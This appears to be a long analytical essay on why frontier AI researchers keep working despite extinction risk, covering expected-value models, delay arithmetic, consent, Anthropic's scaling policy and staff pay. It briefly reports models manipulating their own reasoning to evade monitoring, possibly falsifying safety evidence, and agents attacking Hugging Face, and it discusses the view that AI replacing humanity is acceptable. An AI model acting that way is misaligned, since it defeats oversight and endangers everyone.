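Some people in the field think superintelligence would be worth the danger even if nobody else were trying to build it, because it might end most disease and poverty, and perhaps ageing. Someone who believes this can put the chance of extinction at 10%, admit that their own work adds to it, and still think the work is right. The arguments about rivals, by contrast, all depend on the assumption that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway.

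This argument relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Amodei has talked in roughly these terms. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him giving a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and adding that this leaves a 75% to 90% chance that "everything goes fine". When he later settled on 25%, TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reported that he still thought the benefits outweighed the risks. His reasons are partly personal. According to Fortune (2025), his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% over the next three or four years. He said this taught him the urgency of solving such problems, and that AI may be the only way to deal with biology that is "beyond human scale".

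The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI in 2023, wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he would accept a risk of up to 2%, a limit he called his "Faust parameter". He argued that humanity faces so many other threats that AI's help against them would be worth that risk. Amodei's estimate is far above Aaronson's limit. Carlsmith, who also puts the risk in double digits, doesn't think the benefits currently justify it.

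### What extra wealth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much risk different benefits would be worth. Charles Jones is a Stanford economist who studies growth. In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer every year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as:

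*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

Here *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. Americans spend about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. With *δ* at 1% and *g* at 10%, it makes sense to start using AI, since 1% × 6 is less than 10%. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra money. They should stop using AI once *v* reaches 10.

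How long people should go on depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If doubling their income halves what another dollar is worth to them, they should go on for 40 years, and would end up 55 times richer after taking a 33% risk of extinction. If doubling their income cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, with a total risk of 4%. If it cuts the value to an eighth, the total risk worth taking is only 2%. And if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration, so the main lesson is how much the answer depends on them.

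In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the technology. He also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich immediately, and one that doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| What doubling income does to the value of another dollar | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
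|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it to about a half | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Cuts it to a quarter | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Cuts it to an eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth wouldn't justify a 10% risk, because there is a limit to how much better money can make a life. Longer lives would justify more than twice that risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does, and years of life are also what extinction would take away. In the top row, people would risk almost everything for infinite wealth, which Jones finds unappealing. So people who accept a double-digit risk need to rely mainly on what AI could do for health, as Amodei does, and much less on economic growth.

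### Forty years or four hundred

Suppose someone has 40 years left to live but would have 400 if superintelligence went well. If *x* is the chance that it kills them immediately, they break even when:

(1 − *x*) × 400 = 40

This gives *x* = 90%. At any lower risk, building superintelligence increases their life expectancy, so a person can accept an enormous risk without being suicidal or indifferent to death.

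Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes this argument at length. It surprised many readers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to bring the danger to public attention. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 years without it. Life expectancy would then be the same with or without superintelligence if the risk of extinction from building it were 97%. If it added only 20 years, this break-even risk would be 33%.

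These figures value a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who value each year 3% less than the one before. For them, his formulas give a break-even risk of 44% instead of 97%, and about 41% if a successful outcome means 400 years. He concedes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, although the toss wouldn't change their life expectancy. Much of the willingness to accept a 90% risk therefore comes from giving full weight to centuries that most people hardly think about. But even 41% is well above Hubinger's 10%.

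A more serious limitation is that all these figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. Hardly anyone has to make that choice.

### Why accepting the risk doesn't mean hurrying

Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and five more years of safety research would lower it to 5%. About 60 million people die every year, so if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, waiting would mean 300 million more deaths. But lowering the risk by five percentage points saves 400 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. Waiting is better by 100 million lives, even for someone who would accept the 10% risk if the only alternative were never to build it.

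More generally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, which is 60 million annual deaths divided by 8 billion people. This rule favors haste because it assumes that superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, though people would need time to test new treatments and get them to everyone. The rule also treats a 90-year-old's death as just as great a loss as a child's, which makes sense only if the 90-year-old would otherwise have become young again.

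Bostrom has a formula for the same trade-off. If safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate and future years count in full, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, *m*₁ is that chance after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If the risk halves every five years, *r* is about 0.139. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, which means people live another 40 years on average. The formula then gives a threshold of about 15%, so someone facing a 10% risk should launch at once.

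That contradicts the simple count because of *m*₀. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that only about 0.8% of people die each year. Most people face a low risk of death for decades and a high one at the end, but his model spreads the risk evenly over their lives. This makes its death rate for the next few years about three times too high. With *m*₀ at 0.8%, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 5%, which takes five years. His model therefore overstates the case for haste when the delay is short.

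Under most of his assumptions, the best delay is a few years or less. Long delays are best only if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

Bostrom also distinguishes between delaying the development of AGI and pausing once it can be built but before it is widely deployed. Once researchers have the real system, they can test it directly and use it in safety research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about another year. A pause at that stage would therefore reduce risk more than an equally long pause earlier, and in many of his scenarios it is worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular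 policy.

Bostrom's plan supports today's capability researchers more than anything else in his paper, because it gives them a reason to work faster now. But it works only if safety research later speeds up as expected and companies then pause development to do it. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, says in *Import AI 445* (2026) that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, since stopping slightly too early or too late could be disastrous.

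### Who benefits from haste

People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. An 85-year-old may not live to see a safer version, whereas a healthy 25-year-old can probably wait ten years for one. Jones likewise finds that very poor people should be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. Bostrom adds that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch sooner.

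This result is uncomfortable for many frontier AI researchers. A well-paid researcher in their twenties, as Coxon was, is among those with the best reasons to wait. They could still argue for moving quickly to help the sick and the poor, but they would then be deciding how much danger other people should face.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive. In a note introducing an online version, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse future generations too, but left this for later work that "might never get done". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites Bostrom's own conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If their lives count as much as ours, a five-year delay that leads to 300 million deaths is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by just three in a hundred million.

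Waiting could also endanger future generations, because superintelligence might protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with that from all other threats combined. Most people who give AI a 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade presumably think the risk is that large. For them, concern for future generations is a reason to go slower, as long as researchers make good use of the extra time.

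Jones found one case in which caring more about the future makes people willing to take larger risks. If AI halves the death rate and later generations count almost as much as people alive today, the acceptable risk in his model is over 90%. This is because future people would also live longer, and there would be more of them, since he holds the birth rate fixed. In a simpler version with a stable number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so the acceptable risk is 50%. But both figures also depend on assuming that if AI isn't built now, it never will be. If a later generation could build it more safely, the people after them would live longer anyway, and there would be much less reason to take the risk today.

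### Whether anyone asked the patients

Bostrom's comparison to surgery leaves out that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first.

Häggström doesn't think every person on Earth should have a veto, because that would rule out almost any large project. But if people can't opt out, the medical idea of informed consent doesn't really apply. He suggests democratic consent instead, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange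 for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but companies have no better evidence that people would accept the risk.

Most people also couldn't have consented to a risk they hadn't heard of. Axios reported in September 2026 that millions had only just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. People who favor moving fast can reply that dying patients haven't agreed to a delay either. That is a good reason to ask the public about both the risk and the harm of waiting, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for everyone.

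Engineers usually keep a danger very small when people can't easily opt out of it. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. A 10% extinction risk is at least ten thousand times higher. A higher risk could reasonably be acceptable for AI because it might bring benefits a bridge can't, such as a cure for cancer, but AI also puts far more people in danger.

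Even if the public agreed to some level of risk, that level would have to cover all future models combined. Häggström points out that a company might accept a 2% risk of extinction for one model, then again for the next, while its competitors did the same. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

### Private gain and shared loss

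Developers would die along with everyone else, but their incentives still differ from other people's because they can expect a larger share of the benefits. Suppose that a successful launch is worth an extra 20 years of life to most people, and that wealth, fame and influence make it worth an extra 100 to a company's founder. If the founder and everyone else have 40 years left, most people break even at a 33% risk of extinction and the founder at 71%. At any risk between those figures, the founder would gain from a launch that made most people worse off.

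Some of these private gains are not financial. Musk has said that AI will most likely be good for humanity, but that if it weren't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". His satisfaction at seeing it would not compensate anyone else.

People who care about humanity can also take too much risk if they don't care enough. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a hypothetical developer deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that this model will become a threat to humanity, and values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, that 1% chance of losing humanity's future matters less than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would be a bigger loss, so they go ahead. If the threat meant that everyone died, this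 decision would kill 80 million people in expectation.

A researcher could avoid this mistake by leaving personal rewards out of the calculation and counting everyone's life equally. The argument from benefits would still hold if AI's medical benefits were large enough, but it would then favour delaying AI whenever delay made it safer quickly enough.

### If AI replaced humanity

A few people think the disappearance of humans wouldn't necessarily be the worst outcome. The best-known is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him asking his audience to imagine AI systems taking over and killing everyone, and then asking whether it would be so bad if some other "form of intelligent life" came after us. He says it is arrogant to think that our form should last forever, when we succeeded many earlier ones. Google's co-founder Larry Page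 took a similar position in an argument with Elon Musk. He expected that people would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

The moral argument for this is that if an AI could think, feel and care about things as much as a person, it would be hard to explain why its life mattered less just because it wasn't human. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and change the world. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that it would be unethical to control powerful AI as if it were a slave, and that people should sometimes regard such systems more as citizens than as tools. He made exceptions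 for systems such as self-driving cars.

But one can believe that AI systems deserve rights without believing that they have a right to replace us. The comparison with children also fits a gradual change that people choose much better than one in which machines kill them. Even if the successors had wonderful lives, eight billion people would have died without agreeing to it. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have experiences. If it had none, or cared only about some trivial goal, nobody would be left to enjoy the future that was supposed to make up for human extinction.

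No reliable figures show how many researchers agree with Sutton or Page. Their view could justify building superintelligence at almost any risk of human extinction, but it doesn't explain why Hubinger, Marks or Carlsmith stay in their jobs, because all three treat extinction as a catastrophe to prevent.

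## "The time to stop has not yet come"

A researcher can expect superintelligence to be deadly and still see little harm in building the next model, because the next model won't be a superintelligence. Hubinger, for example, thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about what comes later. On this view, developers will eventually reach a point where they should stop or slow down sharply, but they haven't reached it yet.

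In Eth's 2023 list, the reason was that AGI was far enough away. That is much harder to defend now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. People who make the argument today need to say what they are waiting for and how they will recognise it.

### Why stopping later could be better

In September 2026, Amodei argued that a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing such behaviour. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

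If safety researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023, a month of their work is worth much more now than it was then. But they will probably learn even more from next year's models, so this reasoning alone would always favour waiting a little longer to stop. It can justify stopping only when combined with an estimate of how fast the danger is growing.

Work on stronger models has also produced safety methods. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before they answer. Once OpenAI had built them, its researchers could read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki says this became an extremely important tool, but that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more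 without writing it out.

Halting too early might also waste political support. Carlsmith, who wants society to be able to restrain AI development, warns that badly judged restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. It could also create an "overhang", in which progress builds up during the halt and then reaches a society that has had no chance to adapt.

Suppose the public would tolerate only a one-year pause. If a year of research on today's models would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a year on 2028's models would lower it by five, it would be better to save the pause until 2028. But that advantage disappears if getting from today's models to 2028's adds four points of risk, or if by then nobody can stop.

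### Asking for a brake before deciding to use it

Several people who signed the July letter take this position. In a comment that akrolsmir saved, Jeremy Hadfield, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, writes that he doesn't believe the pace of development is "yet dangerous". He thinks AI's growing role in AI research could make it dangerous over the next couple of years, and he has seen the pace pressure companies to cut corners on safety. He calls having the option to slow down "a no-brainer".

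Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, is more wary of using that option. She calls deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary and could do more harm than good if badly designed. But she doesn't think anyone could safely invent it during a crisis, so she wants researchers and governments to build and test the tools for it now. Deciding to use them would require rigorous evidence and broad international consensus.

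It makes sense to build a brake before agreeing on when to use it. But neither Hadfield nor Song says what evidence would persuade them that it was time to stop. Song's standard would be particularly hard to meet, because if slowing down requires broad international consensus, one major AI power could block it by refusing to agree.

People who do the same kind of work also disagree about timing. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, says only that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous" and that it seems prudent to be able to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is "quite afraid" of every path that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

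### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold lets a company choose its stopping point in advance. The company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and says which safeguards it will need before it goes further. In the strict version, it stops if the safeguards aren't ready.

People who disagree about the danger can accept the same threshold for stopping. A sceptic who thinks models will never reach it loses nothing by agreeing, and a worried researcher gets a promise that the company will stop if they do. A threshold also lets people check the claim that the time to stop has not yet come.

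Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets several thresholds. A model reaches one if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and security measures against model theft. A model reaches another threshold, for recursive self-improvement, if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

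Companies know how to filter questions about pathogens, even if determined users sometimes get past the filters. They have no comparable safeguard for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic also warns that the model might have manipulated much of the evidence for that argument.

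### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

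In October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise but gave itself more discretion over when the promise applied. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, it required a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also allowed six months of accumulated improvements, up from three, before a model needed a full reassessment. Anthropic no longer automatically required stronger safeguards when a model could copy itself and adapt without human help, because it had decided that its original threshold for this ability was too low to warrant them.

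There were reasonable arguments for these changes. Fixed tests, for instance, can miss new dangers. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But the changes made it harder for an outsider to show that the company had reached a point where it had promised to stop.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

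Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
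| A close race in which some competitors lack adequate safeguards | No general commitment to delay |

The last row describes the situation that people who fear a race worry about most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, so changing it didn't break the company's own rules. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to stop. Any employee who had stayed because of the promise needed a new reason to stay.

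The February version also introduced regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, which most staff can read in full, and kept a way for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Both could help employees judge for themselves whether it is time to stop. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

### From "not yet" to "slow down"

Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

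Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. They could secure critical computer networks, stop rogue agents and help invent protection against new threats, such as engineered pathogens. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Yet OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier. He says this doesn't mean he thinks researchers as a group should greatly accelerate AI research. His phrase "for much longer" includes no date or test for telling when that time is up.

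By September, Amodei had concluded that it was time to slow down, but not to stop. His reasons were that AI had begun to drastically speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" after building a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days as an experiment.

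Eli Lifland, who models AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, his estimates are about two weeks and four weeks. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A six-week delay to a single pretraining run, which Anthropic had also adopted, gains only two or three days in his model.

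Lifland welcomes the proposal but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks.

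On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but want to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal does require evidence before each step, but OpenAI describes the limits as "evolving", so a company could keep raising them.

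The proposal refers to a measure called perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had recommended a week earlier. It shows how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = *e*^*L*

Here *L*, the model's loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that came next. If the model always gave the correct word or part a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could set a value that no company may go below until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

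Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage that companies use to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete system for pacing would need to make up for them.

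### Why the stopping point can keep moving

Companies have a strong interest in passing their own tests. Under Anthropic's February policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. Even honest decision-makers could get this wrong, because the evidence will often be ambiguous and they have commercial reasons to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

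The temptation to keep going is greatest at the most important thresholds. A company in a race wants a model that can do the work of a top research team, so when it reaches that threshold, it has the most to lose by stopping.

Each new model can also look like a small step, but the risks add up, as in Häggström's example of a company that accepts a 2% risk with every release. Even if each generation carries only a 1% risk of extinction, the total over ten generations is:

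1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If a company releases ten generations of models and accepts a 1% extinction risk for each, the total risk is about 10%. That is close to Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, although nobody approved a risk above 1%. If the company limited the total to 5%, it would have to stop after five generations. To keep the total for all ten below 1%, it could accept a risk of only about 0.1% per generation.

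The risk from each generation of models might fall as researchers learn from earlier ones, or rise as models become more powerful. If it started at 1% and doubled with each generation, the total risk would reach 28% after five generations. AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the time between generations, leaving less time to notice the risk rising.

Competitors may have caught up by the time a company reaches its threshold. If two companies both adopt Anthropic's promise to delay if they are clearly ahead, neither has to stop when they are level, and each can give the other as the reason. Each can also argue that its own model adds little to the danger because the other company's model exists anyway. This is the replaceability argument applied to companies, and it can likewise mean that no one accepts responsibility for much of the harm.

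### What would make a threshold binding

Someone other than the developer has to decide whether a model has passed. Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal to go ahead unless a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards. He would expect a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Pachocki also wants widely mandated standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

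The rule also has to cover training and internal use, because a model can help build its successor without going on sale. Amodei wants governments to be able to block both. He also wants companies to remain legally liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. One obvious reason is that nobody could sue after an extinction.

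When the evidence is unclear, a company can continue if a regulator has to prove that its model is dangerous, but must stop if the company has to prove that the model is safe. Because no one understands much about aligning superintelligence, who has the burden of proof could determine whether the company stops more often than the exact level of the threshold does.

Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. He thinks limiting the computing power companies use for AI research is more promising. Inspectors could check such a limit, or a waiting period, more easily than a claim about a model's goals. Song warns that arbitrary thresholds could miss the real risks while stifling innovation. That is a real drawback, but a crude rule that leaves companies no room for argument may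 protect people better than a more accurate one that they can dispute.

Finally, companies shouldn't be able to relax the rule as they approach the threshold. At Anthropic, the board can approve a change after consulting the trust, and the company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Requiring a year's notice or an outside body's consent for any relaxation would make it much harder to move the threshold when a valuable model was about to reach it.

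A researcher who thinks it is too early to stop could make a similar commitment by writing down what would make them stop capability work, such as their company automating most of its research without outside review. They could give a copy to someone who would hold them to it. If they can't think of anything to write down, they have some reason for continuing other than "not yet".

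## Scientific interest, pay and a sense of mission

A researcher can reject every argument so far and still have strong reasons to stay. The work is fascinating and extremely well paid, and many researchers think it is the most important work in the world. These reasons may explain why someone who fears extinction doesn't resign, but they don't show that building superintelligence is right.

### "Technically sweet"

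The best-known remark about scientific temptation comes from Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He made it on 13 April 1954, at a US Atomic Energy Commission hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance (edited transcript in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He was explaining why, in October 1949, a committee he chaired had advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer said he could hardly imagine the committee taking the same tone if it had known of the far more promising approach that physicists had by early 1951. When you see something "technically sweet", he said, "you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only once it works. He added that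 this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

The committee stopped raising moral objections once the president ordered the programme in January 1950, before the new ideas arrived, so curiosity about those ideas can't explain why it stopped. Oppenheimer's remark sounds like an admission that a good enough idea can overcome a moral objection, but he also said that, with the later knowledge, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon from the Soviet Union. A better design makes a bomb easier for everyone to build, so it strengthens the argument that the bomb is inevitable as well as the desire to try.

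The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation between Geoffrey Hinton, who was then working at Google, and Nick Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

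People have little to gain from admitting that curiosity drives their work, which makes the admission more believable than a nobler reason would be. But when Hinton described the appeal of the research to Bostrom, he also said that AI would not arrive before 2070, so its worst effects seemed half a century away. A researcher who expects superintelligence within ten years has much stronger reasons to weigh against their curiosity.

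Current researchers usually give other reasons in public. Coxon's colleagues talked about a race they couldn't stop, and Marks cited commercial incentives and careless rivals. Carlsmith said he expected to learn a lot about how companies build these systems, but this was one modest reason among several. Some career moves also suggest an interest in the work itself. According to *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, Peter Bailis left his position as chief technology officer of the software company Workday to become an ordinary engineer at Anthropic. He may have wanted to be closer to the research, though Anthropic's shares were also a good reason to move.

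Curiosity is a stronger reason to stay at a frontier AI company than at a company in most other fields, because a pretraining researcher who leaves can't train a comparable model at a university. A slowdown would conflict with a desire to see what the next model can do, but someone who mainly wants to understand how models work could still spend years studying existing ones.

### What frontier companies pay

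OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public. Altman holds no equity and earns a salary of about $76,000, so pay can't be why he stays.

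A less famous employee might earn $935,000 a year, based on an anonymous post cited in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI reportedly offered a software engineer with six years' experience a $385,000 salary and $2.2 million in shares spread over four years. Another anonymous post put an Anthropic offer at $620,000.

These sums are small compared with what Anthropic's employees held when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). But early staff own much of this. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates that about 600 employees had more than $100 million and up to 2,800 had more than $10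 million. The median employee therefore had something like $10 million, enough never to need another salary.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each at the offer price, so each would keep roughly $4 billion. The pledge greatly reduces what they stand to gain personally, but not their interest in a high share price, because the price also determines how much they can give. The same is true of employees who plan to donate, and for those who plan to give most of the money to charity, pay can be part of the mission. Nolan (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many early staff came from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible.

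### How vesting sets a price on leaving

Employees usually earn their shares gradually over four years, and a share "vests" when it becomes theirs to keep. Anyone who resigns keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Many companies impose a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests. Fortune (2025) gives the industry standard as 12 months. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. Anthropic's cliff is six months, which is why Coxon left with no equity.

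The table shows what the engineer with $2.2 million in shares would keep after resigning, if the share price stayed the same and shares vested monthly after the cliff.

| Resigns after | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $0 | $0 | $229,000 |
| 11 months | $0 | $504,000 | $504,000 |
| 13 months | $596,000 | $596,000 | $596,000 |
| 24 months | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |

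With a 12-month cliff, an engineer who became alarmed after 11 months could collect $550,000 by waiting one more month. Without a cliff, the extra month is worth about $46,000 in shares, so no single date matters much. More generally:

Cost of leaving now instead of on a later date = (shares vesting before then × their price) + salary until then − pay from another job over the same period

A rising share price makes leaving much more expensive for employees with unvested stock options. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options, which gave them the right to buy shares at an average fixed price of $2.91. At $83 a share, someone who resigned with 100,000 unvested options at that average price would give up about $8 million. A new employee offered the same package at a share price near today's value would get far fewer shares. The people with most to lose are therefore those who joined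 early enough to get cheap options but too late for all of them to have vested.

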